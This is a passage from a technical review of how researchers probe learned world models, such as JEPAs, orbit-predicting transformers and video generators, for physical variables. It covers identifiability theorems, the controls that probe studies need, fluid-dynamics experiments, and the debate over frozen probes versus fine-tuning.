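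Nobody knows the true variables behind natural photographs, so the team probed for labeled properties such as pose, colour and background. Averaged over the nine properties with enough examples, a linear probe on LeJEPA was right 67.7% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Two other methods trained on the same images reached 58.9% and 62.8%, and an untrained network reached 54.5%. These properties were easiest to read from LeJEPA, but 67.7% is weak evidence that it recovered the true variables.

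### How the assumptions compare with physics

The most basic conflict is that the theorem requires a position's next value to depend only on the current position, but it also depends on the current velocity. The observation must also determine the whole state, so the encoder needs a short clip instead of a single frame.

A mass on a frictionless spring shows what can go wrong. Suppose a camera films it ten times per period, in runs with different amplitudes, and x and v are scaled to have the same variance. The pair (x, v) rotates by 36° between frames, so x, v and every linear combination of them have a correlation of cos 36° = 0.81 with their next values. The energy, proportional to x² + v², stays constant within each run, so its correlation is 1. Without a predictor, the objective therefore favours the energy, a quadratic feature, over position and velocity, which is the opposite of what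 happens in the Gaussian world. A predictor could learn the rotation and remove this preference, but then Theorem 1 would no longer apply.

Physical variables also change at different speeds. Klindt and colleagues show that recovering all the variables together requires the fastest to lose its correlation at less than twice the rate of the slowest. Suppose a slow variable has ρ = 0.99 and a fast one has ρ = 0.9. The quadratic function of the slow variable has a correlation of 0.98, and even its tenth-degree polynomial has 0.904, which is still higher than the fast variable's. If training only requires uncorrelated coordinates with equal variance, ten functions of the slow variable will therefore take precedence over the fast variable. The team observed the start of this in an experiment, where the encoder stored the quadratic function of a slow variable in place of a fast one.

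A hidden parameter such as viscosity does not change within a run, so its ρ is 1, which the theorem excludes. Viscosity, its square and its logarithm all have a correlation of 1 between frames, so the objective does not favour the version that a linear probe tests for. It still rewards keeping viscosity in some form if the encoder can compute it from each observation.

Many physical quantities are also bounded, whereas a Gaussian variable has no limits in either direction. A joint can only turn so far, a density cannot be negative, and a ball in a box stays between the walls. Klindt and colleagues reply that the variables that matter for a task often combine many small influences, which makes them roughly Gaussian, though they call this an argument and not evidence. This seems more plausible for the average temperature of a region than for the angle of a joint. Angles also pose a problem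 because they wrap around, so 359° is next to 1°. *Beyond Gaussian Worlds* (2026) extends the theory to angles, directions and other variables on curved spaces. It finds that the Gaussian's unique status does not carry over to all of them, and recommends a target distribution that matches the geometry of the variables.

The theorems therefore prove that, in one idealized case, a JEPA can recover the state of a world from indirect observations, but they do not imply that a JEPA trained on physical data has done so.

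### Using footprints to undo the rotation

Even in the ideal case, LeJEPA recovers the hidden state only up to a rotation. The rotation doesn't affect a planner that uses only distances, but it is a problem for a user who wants to change one variable without changing the others. No test of the hidden state's distribution can detect the rotation, because rotating an isotropic Gaussian leaves its distribution unchanged. *DSReg* (Zheng, Klindt and colleagues, 2026) instead looks at how the observations depend on the hidden state.

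Suppose an object's position affects three observed numbers and its colour affects two others, making five links between variables and observations. If a hidden state stores the sum and difference of position and colour, each coordinate affects all five numbers, making ten links. DSReg searches for the rotation of the hidden state with the fewest links. In practice, it fits a linear regression from hidden state to observation around each of many points in the hidden space, then chooses the rotation that minimizes the total size of the coefficients. This requires no labels or trained decoder and does not change the encoder.

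The method recovers each variable up to order and sign. The main extra assumption behind this result is that no two variables have the same footprint. Footprints may overlap, and one may contain another, as when lighting affects every pixel and an object's position affects only some. In the team's simulations, recovery was nearly perfect when footprints differed even slightly and failed when they were identical. With encoders trained on rendered images, DSReg matched a rotation fitted with the true labels. The team has not yet tested DSReg on a physical robot.

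The proof also assumes that the effects of different variables on an observed number do not cancel in a fixed proportion. Position and velocity can violate this condition when the observation consists of two successive frames. The later frame depends only on the current position x, and the earlier one only on the previous position, which is x − v if frames are one time unit apart. Raising x and v by the same amount leaves the earlier frame unchanged, so their effects cancel. Storing x and v gives one link for each number in the later frame and two for each in the earlier one. Another rotation stores the previous position and a mixture of x and v, which swaps these counts between the frames and gives the same total. Since both have the same number of links, the guarantee does not single out velocity for this input.

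### Using actions to separate the variables

Actions provide another way to tell variables apart. In *I Act Therefore I Am*, Liu, Huang and Shi (2026) study a world in which each variable's next value depends on the action, some of the current variables and its own noise. This world fits mechanics better than the LeJEPA world because velocity can affect the next position. They train the encoder together with a model that predicts the next hidden state from the current one and the action, and they reward hidden states that retain information. *On the Identifiability of Controlled World Models* (2026) also studies worlds with actions.

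Liu and colleagues prove that at the optimum each coordinate depends on exactly one true variable. The coordinates can be in any order, and each can be a stretched or curved version of its variable, for example v³ instead of v. A user can then find velocity in a single coordinate, but a linear probe may not recover it perfectly.

This result requires two extra assumptions: the observation must determine the full state, and the actions must change the variables' behaviour in sufficiently different ways. For d variables, the theorem requires at least 2d + 1 actions, or five for the position and velocity of one object moving along a line. If the noise is Gaussian, the actions must change the amount of noise as well as the average next values. This is hard to meet in physical systems, since a push changes an object's velocity but often doesn't affect the noise.

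The team scored recovery by matching each coordinate to a different true variable and averaging the correlations. In simulations, the score rose from 0.86 with five actions to 0.96 with fifty. It fell when the actions changed only the averages or only the noise. It also dropped from 0.96 to 0.53 as the team removed parts of the observation. Recovery was also poor when prediction had less than half the weight in the two-part training objective.

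On four simulated control tasks with camera images, their model matched individual variables better than two other JEPA world models did. On one of the tasks, a nonlinear decoder recovered the state from a competing model with an R² of 0.989, but that model's one-to-one matching score was only 0.485. It had kept nearly all the information about the state without giving each variable its own coordinate.

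## Reading a variable with a probe, and the controls it needs

A linear probe on a hidden state of 128 numbers has 128 adjustable weights, and it can score well even if training the simulator added no information about the variable to the hidden state. The score means little unless the probe is tested on runs it was not fitted to and its score is compared with a baseline.

### The procedure

The researcher freezes the network, feeds it runs for which the true values of the variable are available, and stores the hidden state at each frame. The runs then go into three groups, for fitting, tuning and testing. On the first group, a ridge regression finds the weights w and the constant b that minimize

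Σ (y − w·h − b)² + λ‖w‖²,

where h is the hidden state and y the true value. The second term penalizes large weights. Some coordinates of a hidden state nearly duplicate each other, and without the penalty a regression can give them huge weights of opposite sign, which fit the noise in the first group and fail on new runs. The researcher picks the λ that works best on the second group and computes R² on the third.

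All frames from a run must go on the same side of the train/test split. Suppose there are 100 runs, each with its own viscosity, and a hidden state of 128 numbers that only identifies the run's starting pattern. If the runs' average hidden states are linearly independent, some linear rule maps each average to the correct viscosity, whatever the viscosities are. If frames are split at random, the test frames come from the same 100 runs, so the rule scores well even though it can't predict the viscosity of new runs.

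The size of this error varies. *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context* (2026) compares the two kinds of split for language models reading long random sequences, in which the quantity of interest changes slowly. Across 240 combinations of model and sequence type, the median R² was 0.986 with a random split and 0.976 on held-out sequences, but in one case the scores were 0.88 and 0.74. Some work on world models still uses random splits. *World Model Control by Trajectory Reachability Metrics* (2026) uses one to probe for position, and notes that the result does not measure generalization to new episodes. *Interpreting Physics in Video World Models* (2026) uses grouped cross-validation, which keeps related examples together and tests on each group in turn. This is useful when runs are scarce.

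A correct split does not explain why a probe succeeds. Each of the following controls rules out one wrong explanation.

| Control | False conclusion it prevents |
|---|---|
| Untrained network of the same design | Training made the variable readable, when the wiring alone does |
| Probe on the raw input | The network worked the variable out, when the input already shows it, or discarded it, when the input never contained it |
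| Shuffled labels | The hidden state carries the variable, when the probe has memorized the answers |
| Model trained on non-physical dynamics | The network learned the physics, when any prediction task would have given similar features |
| Removal of elapsed time | The hidden state carries enstrophy, when it only carries how late the frame is |
| New conditions | The probe reads the variable, when it reads something that accompanies it in the fitting data |

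### Untrained networks

An untrained network has random weights, but its hidden state still contains many different nonlinear functions of the input. A regression can combine enough of them into almost any smooth function. *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?* (Kutluozen, Internò and Klindt, 2026) demonstrates this in a world with only two variables, which go through random cosine functions and then a random network. A linear probe recovered both variables almost perfectly once the network had about 100 hidden units.

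Real inputs are harder, but a probe on an untrained network can still score high. In *RigidBench*, Jain and Wu (2026) probed the video generator Wan 2.2 for the positions of falling and colliding objects. A linear probe's R², averaged over layers and noise levels, was 0.71 on the trained network and 0.39 on the same network with random weights. Both versions get their input from Wan's trained video compressor, so the comparison shows only what training added after the compressor.

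A probe can miss what training changed, so a small gap between its scores on trained and untrained networks does not mean that training achieved nothing. *Interpreting GFlowNets for Drug Discovery* (2025) describes a network that assembles drug-like molecules. A probe for drug-likeness scored 0.586 on the trained network and 0.581 on an untrained one, although only the trained network could produce good molecules.

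### Raw inputs

A probe on the raw input shows how well a variable can be read without the network. In the land-water study described earlier, a regression on past rain did nearly as well as a probe on the model's hidden state. A probe on the input can also show that the network did not cause a failure to recover a variable. For example, in *Counterfactual Action Evaluation, Observation Bottlenecks, and Representation Geometry*, Subramanian (2026) trained small JEPAs on simulated soft objects pushed by a varying force. Each object had one of three stiffnesses, and the inputs were maps of density and velocity.

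Probes for stiffness did hardly better than guessing on the full-resolution maps, and even on the simulator's exact record of positions, velocities and deformations. They were always right when given the material constants themselves, so the probing code worked. Subramanian concludes that the probes failed because these pushes reveal too little about stiffness, not because of the encoder. The conclusion is reasonable but depends on the estimators, a linear probe and a small neural network with fixed settings. As with mass in the pushed-object world, a stronger estimator might find information that these missed. A raw-input probe shows only what the same simple readout can do without the network being probed, so it does not replace a recovery reference.

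### Shuffled labels and probe capacity

The concern about memorization comes from research on language models. In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) trained probes to label each word in a sentence with one of 45 parts of speech. They then gave every word in the vocabulary a random label, the same at each occurrence, which a probe could learn only by memorizing words. They defined selectivity as a probe's accuracy on parts of speech minus its accuracy on the random labels.

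| Probe | Real labels | Random labels | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Small neural network | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |

The neural network probe's accuracy on the real task was therefore poor evidence about the language model, because the probe could do nearly as well on a meaningless task. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) reviews the debate that followed. Some researchers prefer simple probes, because a complex one may infer features that the original model doesn't use. Others argue that the most powerful probe best estimates how much information is present. A linear probe suits the question of whether a variable is easy to read, and a flexible one suits the question of whether the information is present at all.

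The shuffled-label control works differently in physics. In language, a probe can raise its score by memorizing each word's label, because the same words recur in the test sentences. Memorizing doesn't help when the test set consists of new runs. Jain and Wu's probes, including the neural-network ones, scored about zero with shuffled labels and a split by video. This rules out leakage between the training and test videos, but the neural-network probe could still be computing the position itself. An untrained network is a better check for this. Switching from a linear to a neural-network probe raised the untrained network's score from 0.39 to 0.77 and the trained network's from 0.71 to 0.88. Much of what the neural-network probe reads therefore doesn't depend on training.

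For a hidden parameter such as viscosity, the labels have to be shuffled between whole runs, so that all frames from a run share one label. If each frame gets its own random viscosity, the probe can't memorize a value for the run, and the control won't reveal that frames from the same run are in both the training and test sets.

A probe's error can also be expressed as a percentage of its error with shuffled labels. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider (2026), in *Understanding the Limits of Latent World Models*, probed three types of world model on a pendulum, a pole on a cart and a two-joint arm. In most conditions, the error for positions was at most 7% of the shuffled-label error. For velocities it ranged from 3% to 22%, and it was much larger in models trained on images than in models that received the exact state. Even 22% is fairly accurate. It corresponds to an R² of about 0.95 if the two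 sets of errors have similar distributions, because R² depends on squared errors. The comparison does not show how much of this accuracy came from training.

### Time, false physics and new conditions

Many quantities in a decaying flow fall steadily. If elapsed time explains 60% of the variance in log enstrophy, a hidden state that tracks only the frame number could score 0.6. To remove this effect, one fits log enstrophy to elapsed time on the training runs, subtracts the fitted value in every run, and probes for the remainder, on which the frame number scores zero.

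Training a second network on false physics, then probing it, tests whether the probe's result depends on training with the real dynamics. Belinkov describes a precedent with language models. Researchers built training data in which a linguistic property had the same value in every example, so it could not help with the task. Probes still recovered the property from the trained models.

Testing a probe under new conditions, by holding out a range of conditions or changing the scene's appearance, shows whether it relies on a coincidence in the fitting data, such as heavier objects also having more drag. Passing this test does not prove that the network learned the variable either. In Kutluozen and colleagues' two-variable world, probes on random networks of small or moderate width did poorly outside the fitting range, but probes on very wide random networks did nearly as well as probes on trained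 networks.

### Six models of a decaying flow

Modgil's three fluid studies, which supplied several numbers in earlier sections, include four of these controls. The last study is about steering. For each study, Modgil fixed the hypotheses, pass marks and analysis code in advance and opened the test data once. Modgil worked alone and used one consumer graphics card, 64 × 64 grids and one small type of encoder, so the results provide little evidence about larger models or three-dimensional flow.

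Study 1 simulated 2,000 runs of unstirred two-dimensional flow. Each run started with 2 to 12 vortices or with random eddies. Three quarters of the runs had a viscosity between 0.003 and 0.05, and the other quarter had zero viscosity. Each encoder turned the velocity field of one frame into an 8 × 8 map with 128 features per cell, and the probe took the average of each feature over the map as its input. Modgil trained three copies of each model.

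| Model | Training task |
|---|---|
| JEPA | From two frames, predict the feature map one or four frames later |
| Pooled JEPA | The same, but predict only the 128 averages |
| Pixel predictor | Predict the later velocity field itself |
| Static model | Give two shifted, rotated or mirrored copies of one frame the same hidden state |
| Non-physical JEPA | The JEPA's task, on flows whose waves fade and shift at random rates without interacting |
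| Untrained network | None |

The hypothesis was that the JEPA organizes its hidden state around fluid quantities better than the untrained network does. The first criterion required the JEPA to improve sufficiently on the untrained network for at least three of five quantities. One of the three had to be the Okubo–Weiss fraction, the share of the area where rotation outweighs deformation. Modgil required it so that the JEPA could not pass merely by encoding how strong the flow was. An improvement was sufficient if the JEPA's R² was at least 0.20 higher or if the JEPA halved the variance that the untrained network left unexplained. For log enstrophy, where the untrained network scored 0.727, an R² of 0.864 was enough.

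The second criterion required an R² for log viscosity of at least 0.6 and at least 0.3 above the untrained network. The third concerned the prominence of enstrophy. These are the R² values on test runs, after removal of elapsed time for all quantities except viscosity:

| Quantity | Untrained | JEPA | Pooled JEPA | Pixel predictor | Static | Non-physical JEPA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log enstrophy | 0.727 | 0.930 | 0.862 | 0.890 | 0.973 | 0.956 |
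| Log palinstrophy (how sharply vorticity varies in space) | 0.437 | 0.746 | 0.665 | 0.733 | 0.900 | 0.802 |
| Log vortex count | 0.531 | 0.752 | 0.637 | 0.521 | 0.842 | 0.789 |
| Okubo–Weiss fraction | 0.456 | 0.507 | 0.423 | 0.270 | 0.673 | 0.504 |
| Log dissipation (rate of energy loss) | 0.134 | 0.176 | 0.148 | 0.156 | 0.191 | 0.178 |
| Log viscosity, from two frames | 0.481 | 0.457 | 0.317 | 0.710 | 0.699 | 0.522 |

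The JEPA failed all three criteria. Enstrophy, palinstrophy and vortex count met the first criterion's threshold, but the Okubo–Weiss fraction did not. The gain for vortex count fell below the threshold when Modgil averaged the hidden state over small shifts of the input, which suggests that the gain came partly from a lower sensitivity to the eddies' exact positions.

The JEPA trained on real dynamics had an R² of 0.930 for enstrophy, but the JEPA trained on false dynamics scored higher, and so did the static model, whose training contained no information about time. The static model was the best on all five quantities in the first criterion. Without these controls, the 0.930 would have looked like evidence that the JEPA had learned fluid dynamics. Training made enstrophy easier to read, but these results give no evidence that learning the real dynamics was the reason.

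The comparison is not perfectly fair. The non-physical flows change less from frame to frame, which makes them easier to predict, and the static model trained on shifted and rotated frames that the JEPA never received. The JEPA's validation loss was also still falling slowly when training stopped, at 60% of what copying the current frame would give, while the pixel predictor's had levelled off at 3.5%. A longer run might have raised the JEPA's scores.

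Modgil tested new conditions by keeping a band of Reynolds numbers out of training. Errors in that band were 0.71 to 1.46 times those in neighbouring bands, so the test revealed no breakdown. It was a mild test, because the training data included flows with Reynolds numbers both above and below the band.

### What this says about viscosity

Under the energy-decay rule, log dissipation equals log viscosity plus log enstrophy plus a constant. Probes recover enstrophy well from most of the networks, but none scores above 0.19 for dissipation. They lack the viscosity term, because a single frame contains little information about viscosity. That term matters because viscosity varies 17-fold between runs, compared with fourfold for initial enstrophy.

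With two frames, the untrained network scored 0.481. Viscous flows lose their fine eddies sooner, so part of this score probably comes from how smooth the frames look, which a probe can detect without measuring any loss of energy. The JEPA did no better, and no model reached the 0.781 that the second criterion required.

The static model scores 0.699 even though nothing in its training required it to infer viscosity, which has no effect within a single frame. The probe receives the hidden states of both frames and can compare them itself. Scores throughout the row therefore depend on how precisely the encoder records each frame, and a high score does not show that the network inferred viscosity. This may also explain the pixel predictor's 0.710. To reproduce the velocity field, the pixel predictor has to preserve the strength of the flow accurately, whereas a JEPA can drop such detail if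 its hidden states remain predictable.

The same design limits what the negative result shows. The JEPA's predictor also receives two frames, and it could compute something like viscosity while making its forecast. Modgil probed the encoder's output, so the experiment shows only that training did not make viscosity easier to read there.

Results from another group look more favourable to JEPAs. In *Representation Learning for Spatiotemporal Physical Systems*, Qu, Morel and colleagues (2026) trained encoders on clips of several frames, so that the encoder itself could compare frames. They then fitted attentive probes, which learn to weight different parts of the hidden state. On sheared fluid layers, the mean squared error for two parameters, one of them the Reynolds number, was 0.38 for a JEPA and 0.67 for a model trained to fill in masked pixels. On fluid heated from below, the errors were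 0.13 for the JEPA and 0.18 for the masked-pixel model.

These results do not contradict Modgil's, because filling in masked pixels is a different task from forecasting a velocity field. The two encoders also had different architectures, so the training objective may not explain the whole gap. The reported comparison lacks an untrained network as a control, and in Modgil's data such a network explained nearly half the variance in log viscosity. DISCO, which infers a separate evolution rule for each run, had the lowest errors among frozen models, 0.13 and 0.01.

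*Neural operator discovery from heterogeneous trajectories* (2026) reports a clearer success with a similar idea. Its model summarizes each trajectory in a single number, which rises or falls steadily with viscosity. A single number is far less likely to match viscosity by accident than a probe with hundreds of weights. The flows were smooth, with Reynolds numbers from 75 to 400, a range where vortex patterns change gradually with viscosity, so the result may not extend to turbulence.

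### Measuring prominence

A probe can recover a variable that explains very little of the hidden state's variance. Kutluozen and colleagues therefore also run the regression in reverse, predicting the hidden state from the known variables, and measure how much of its variance they explain. Suppose enstrophy e and some irrelevant quantity n are uncorrelated, each with variance 1. A network that stores 3e and n has a total variance of 10, of which enstrophy explains 9, so the reverse R² is 0.9. A network that stores (e + n)/√2 and (e − n)/√2 has a reverse R² of 0.5, although an ordinary probe recovers e perfectly from both networks.

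In the two-variable world, a random network with 1,024 hidden units had an ordinary R² of nearly 1 but a reverse R² of about 0.2. Training the network to output the variables raised the reverse R² to 0.78, and training it with a strong penalty on large weights raised it to 0.99. Pretrained vision networks scored between the random and trained networks.

Modgil measures the prominence of enstrophy using runs without viscosity, in which enstrophy stays constant while the eddies move around. The method standardizes the hidden state and keeps its 32 main directions of variation. Within these, it finds the three slowest directions, meaning those that vary least within a run relative to how much they vary between runs. These steps use no labels. The prominence of enstrophy is the largest absolute correlation between any of these three directions and the log of the initial enstrophy.

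Taking the best of three favours high values, so this measure needs an untrained control too. The untrained network's best slow direction already had a correlation of 0.948 with energy, because energy is half the mean square of the input velocity. A high correlation with energy is therefore not evidence that training helped. For enstrophy, the correlations in Study 1 were 0.51 for the untrained network, 0.36 for the JEPA and 0.82 for the pixel predictor.

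Modgil had not predicted the pixel predictor's result and tested it again on new data. The result held even when all runs began with the same energy, with a correlation of 0.98, compared with 0.18 for an untrained network. Plain autoencoders, which only reproduce the current frame, did equally well, so forecasting was not necessary.

Study 2 tested this on 1,005 new runs with freshly trained autoencoders. Some also used VICReg, a regularizer that keeps each coordinate's variance from collapsing and discourages correlations between coordinates. Modgil's JEPAs also use VICReg.

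| Field that the autoencoder reproduces | VICReg | Prominence of enstrophy | R², log enstrophy | R², log palinstrophy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Velocity | No | 0.860 | 0.862 | 0.700 |
| Velocity | Yes | 0.522 | 0.933 | 0.799 |
| Vorticity | No | 0.799 | 0.806 | 0.694 |
| Vorticity | Yes | 0.650 | 0.955 | 0.912 |

The untrained network's prominence was 0.380, so both plain autoencoders easily passed the preset mark of 0.70. A slow direction that tracks a conserved quantity is therefore weak evidence that a network has learned dynamics. The second prediction was that VICReg would lower prominence by at least 0.20 for both fields. It did for velocity, but the drop for vorticity was only 0.149, and Modgil counts the study as partially supported. The networks from the exploratory stage would have passed on the same test runs, with a drop of 0.262, so the result depends heavily on which copies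 were trained.

The field that the network reproduces also affects which quantity becomes prominent. Modgil split log enstrophy into log energy plus the log of the ratio of enstrophy to energy, and compared the weights of the two parts in the slow direction. When the network reproduced vorticity, the weights were equal, so the direction followed enstrophy alone. When it reproduced the streamfunction, a smoother field whose derivatives give the velocity, log energy had 3.1 times the weight of the log ratio.

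VICReg may also explain the JEPA's low prominence in Study 1. Adding it to the pixel predictor removed about two thirds of that model's lead over a JEPA. A JEPA without a regularizer would test this directly, but such a model collapses.

It is unclear why VICReg has this effect. Modgil suggests that it spreads enstrophy over the hidden state. But mixing the coordinates linearly barely changes how slow the slowest directions are, so spreading would matter mainly if it pushed some of the enstrophy out of the 32 directions that the method keeps. VICReg also made the autoencoders' reconstructions about 25 times less accurate, which could partly explain the lower prominence.

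## Frozen probes or fine-tuning: does an orbit predictor represent gravity?

The probes described so far leave the network unchanged. Another method is to fine-tune the network, training its weights further on a few examples labeled with a physical quantity, and see how well it learns that quantity. The two methods have led to opposite conclusions about whether a network that predicts planetary orbits represents gravity.

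### A transformer that predicts orbits

Kepler described the planets' orbits as ellipses, which was enough to predict them. Newton later explained the ellipses by a force that also accounts for tides and falling objects. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) asked whether a network trained only to predict orbits also learns to represent that force.

They simulated ten million solar systems, each with a star and one to ten planets. They divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins to turn positions into tokens, the discrete symbols that language models also use. They then trained a 109-million-parameter transformer, a network that can draw on everything earlier in a sequence, to predict the next token. On new solar systems, its predictions had an R² above 0.9999. Compared with repeating the last position, its mean squared error was about 6,000 times smaller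 one step ahead and about 1,000 times smaller a hundred steps ahead.

### The inductive bias probe

A few examples are usually consistent with many rules, and a learning algorithm's inductive bias is its tendency to settle on some of those rules over others. Vafa and colleagues argue that a network that has learned Newtonian mechanics should favour rules that depend on the Newtonian state, meaning the relative position, the relative velocity and the masses. Their inductive bias probe works as follows:

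1. Make up a quantity by taking a random linear function of the six numbers in the state, and compute it for 100 points from randomly chosen orbits.
2. Fine-tune a copy of the network on these 100 labels.
3. Repeat this with new quantities until there are 100 fine-tuned copies.
4. Run all the copies on the same new inputs, and measure how far apart the predictions are for each pair of inputs.
5. Compare these distances with those of an oracle, a simple model that receives the true state.

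If the network extrapolates from the state, inputs that get similar predictions from the oracle should also get similar predictions from the network. A plot of the distances between the network's predictions against the distances between the oracle's should then follow a 45° line. The orbit transformer's plot was far from this line. The transformer often made similar predictions for orbits in very different states, and different predictions for orbits in very similar states.

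The team also ran the probe on the board game Othello, scoring whether move sequences that lead to the same board get the same prediction and whether sequences that lead to different boards get different predictions. A score of 1 is perfect and 0 is uninformative. A transformer trained on 20 million games scored 0.70 on the first measure and 0.62 on the second, while an untrained one scored 0.71 and 0.84. Yet the trained network's top choice was a legal move more than 99% of the time. It tended to treat two boards alike if they allowed the same next moves, and predicting legal moves requires no finer distinction.

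The inductive bias probe measures how a network extrapolates from very few labels. A network can do this badly and still hold information from training that helps with a new task. For example, after fine-tuning to tell which player had more pieces, the Othello transformer trained on games reached 96% accuracy, while the untrained one reached 75%.

### Five laws of gravity

In a more direct test, Vafa and colleagues fine-tuned the orbit transformer on the force vectors at 1% of the points on the orbits of the solar system's eight planets. It predicted the force vectors at the remaining points poorly. An oracle that looked up the two most similar labeled states did well on the same task.

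They then fine-tuned the transformer to predict the strength of the force, using 9,000 simulated systems, and applied symbolic regression to its predictions. Symbolic regression searches for a simple formula that fits a set of numbers. Newton's law says that the force is proportional to m₁m₂/r², where m₁ and m₂ are the masses of the planet and the star, and r is the distance between them. Five random samples of the transformer's predictions gave five different formulas, one of which was cos(cos(2.19m₁)). The oracle's predictions gave Newton's law every time. The team concluded that the transformer had no universal law and behaved as if a different law applied to each sample.

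The formulas are weaker evidence than they seem that the network applies a different law to each sample. Planets in the simulation have at most a thousandth of the Sun's mass. If m₁ is in solar masses, 2.19m₁ is always close to zero, and cos(cos(2.19m₁)) is practically constant at 0.54. This suggests that the search found hardly any pattern in the predictions. If so, the formula it returns is largely due to chance. The predicted forces were clearly bad, but that does not show that the law varies between samples.

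Another problem is that the transformer, unlike the oracle, was not given the planets' masses. The simulation leaves out the planets' pull on each other, and the star hardly moves, so the data determine a planet's acceleration but not the force on it, as in the earlier example of an orbit around a fixed sun.

Vafa and colleagues partly addressed the problem of unseen masses. In the solar-system test, they scaled the forces so that each planet's largest force was 1, which removes the mass. In the larger test, they labeled two points in every test system, from which a network could in principle work out the missing factor. They also trained a transformer on pairs of bodies with comparable masses, whose movements around their common centre should reveal both masses. It did no better on a version of the inductive bias probe, and the formula for its forces was m₁/exp(r). The unseen masses therefore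 cannot explain the whole failure, but they make the comparison with the oracle less fair.

### A linear probe on the frozen network

Internò, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Observer Effect in World Models* that fine-tuning destroyed what it was supposed to measure. In February 2026 they repeated the orbit experiment with a protocol they call PhyIP, for Non-Invasive Physical Probe. They froze the network and fit a linear probe from one of its layers to the value of a physical quantity at the next time step, using the same probe weights at every step. They tested the probe on simulations whose parameters, such as the mass of the star, lay outside the training range, then applied symbolic regression to its output.

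These are their results for the force, averaged over 50 out-of-distribution test sets:

| Method | Correlation with the force | Average percentage error |
|---|---|---|
| Linear probe on the frozen network (PhyIP) | 0.91 | 24.5% |
| Neural-network probe on the frozen network | 0.88 | 22.5% |
| Linear probe with separate weights for each time step | 0.96 | 12.1% |
| Linear probe on the raw input | 0.45 | 65.2% |
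| Fine-tuning the last layer | 0.65 | 45.3% |
| Fine-tuning the whole network | 0.05 | 81.5% |

The frozen probe and the fine-tuned network also differed greatly on the orbits of the real planets. For Jupiter, the fine-tuned network's forces had a correlation of about −0.9 with the true ones, so they pointed away from the Sun. The frozen probe's forces had a correlation above 0.85 for most planets, but only about 0.4 for Venus. For Uranus, they followed the right pattern, but their size was off by about 70%.

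A correlation of 0.91 corresponds to an R² of at most 0.83, and the R² is lower where the probe gets the scale wrong, as it did for Uranus. Internò and colleagues also chose the layer by comparing all layers on the same 50 test sets, which makes the score somewhat optimistic. The probe presumably recovered something closer to the planet's acceleration, because an average error of 24.5% would be impossible if the target depended on the planets' masses, which span four orders of magnitude and leave no trace in the orbit.

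The most important gap is the lack of an untrained control network, which the raw-input probe cannot replace. *Correcting a learned physical invariant improves world-model rollouts* (2026) reports that four of six untrained models passed the probe threshold its team had used earlier.

The symbolic formula is less convincing than the correlation. In Newton's law, a star twice as heavy pulls twice as hard at every distance, because the masses multiply 1/r². The best formula from the frozen probe adds 0.1/r² to a sine term, so the star's mass can matter only through the sine term. Internò and colleagues call the sine term residual noise, but at a distance of 10, 0.1/r² is only 0.001, and even a small sine term would outweigh it. One of the other candidate formulas, 1/(1/r + 1.16), describes a force that grows with distance. The 1/r² term in the best formula is encouraging, but the search did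 not find Newton's law.

### What fine-tuning changed

To explain the drop from 0.91 to 0.05, Internò and colleagues compared the network before and after fine-tuning. Weights changed by less than 2% in the early layers and by about 10% in the deeper ones. The team also compared hidden states, using a similarity score that is 1 when two sets differ only by rotation and scale. The score stayed near 1 in the early layers and fell below 0.2 in the deeper ones.

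They then took the 20% of neurons whose weights had changed most and looked for the one that correlated best with each physical quantity. The best correlation fell by about 0.15 for speed and for distance from the star, but hardly changed for mass. They argue that fine-tuning erased the quantities that vary along the orbit. They attribute this to the fine-tuning data, which let the network rely on shortcuts because every orbit was around a star of mass 1.

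The evidence for erasure is weak. Fine-tuning could have spread distance over several neurons without losing it, as in the earlier sum-and-difference example. Fitting a linear probe for distance on the fine-tuned network would test this. Erasure also doesn't fit the data well. The network could most easily have dropped the star's mass, which never varied during fine-tuning, but mass survived while distance, which the force depends on, weakened.

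The learning rate, which sets the size of each weight update, may have contributed too. Internò and colleagues list a rate of 0.001. Vafa and colleagues tried rates up to 0.0005 and found that 0.0002 worked best, but their predicted forces were still poor, so the high rate is not the only cause. Fine-tuning can instead make a variable easier to recover. When Jain and Wu fine-tuned the whole Wan video generator, a linear probe's R² for object position rose from 0.71 to 0.79.

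### Gas layers and a supernova

Internò and colleagues also tested three simulated gas flows from The Well, a public collection of physics simulations. The networks learned to predict the next frame, and the target was the total internal energy, which is the energy of the gas's heat and not of its bulk motion. The table gives the average percentage error on conditions outside the training range:

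| Flow | Frozen linear probe | Fine-tuning the whole network |
|---|---|---|
| Turbulent gas layer | 36.9% | 41.2% |
| Outer layers of a red supergiant star | 18.2% | 21.1% |
| Supernova | 140.4% | 18.3% |

The supernova result is the strongest argument against judging a network by its fine-tuned score. All the networks predicted the explosion badly, and the frozen probes' estimates of its energy had correlations of only about 0.2 or less with the true values. Fine-tuning reduced the error in the energy from 140% to 18%, though the result varied a lot between tests. The network probably learned how to compute the energy from the new labels during fine-tuning, so a good score afterward does not show that the original network represented it. One can check whether the original training mattered by fine-tuning an untrained network on the same labels, as Vafa and colleagues did for Othello but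 not for orbits.

The frozen probe's failure is harder to interpret. Internò and colleagues derive an upper bound on a linear probe's error. The bound grows with the network's forecast error and with the curvature of the probed quantity (how far it is from a linear function of the state). The supernova's energy comes from a lookup table for nuclear matter and may be strongly curved, so the probe could have scored badly even if the network had the information.

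A low forecast error doesn't guarantee a good probe score either. On the red supergiant, two networks based on Fourier transforms had forecast errors of 0.04 and 0.05, while an older convolutional network had 0.09. The probe's error was above 90% on both Fourier networks, compared with 26% on the convolutional one.

In the turbulent layer, symbolic regression gave an energy density of 1.48P, where P is the pressure, close to the exact law of 1.5P. This shows only that the network kept the pressure in its hidden state, because pressure is one of its inputs and the factor of 1.5 comes from the labels used to fit the probe.

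A probe on the raw input should therefore have solved this task without any network, but its correlation was just 0.32. It probably did poorly because it had a separate weight for every grid cell and very few runs to learn from. PhyIP used the same weights in every cell and added up the results. A raw-input probe built the same way would have been the right comparison.

For the red supergiant, the formula was 1.45P + 0.42ρv², where ρ is the density and v the speed towards or away from the star's centre. Internò and colleagues consider the second term a valid correction for kinetic energy because it has the right units. However, internal energy does not include kinetic energy, so the term may only have correlated with internal energy in these simulations.

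In the two flows where the frozen probe worked, fine-tuning did almost as well. Fine-tuning caused severe damage only in the orbit experiment, so it is doubtful that it generally destroys physical information.

### Force-based and ellipse-based solutions

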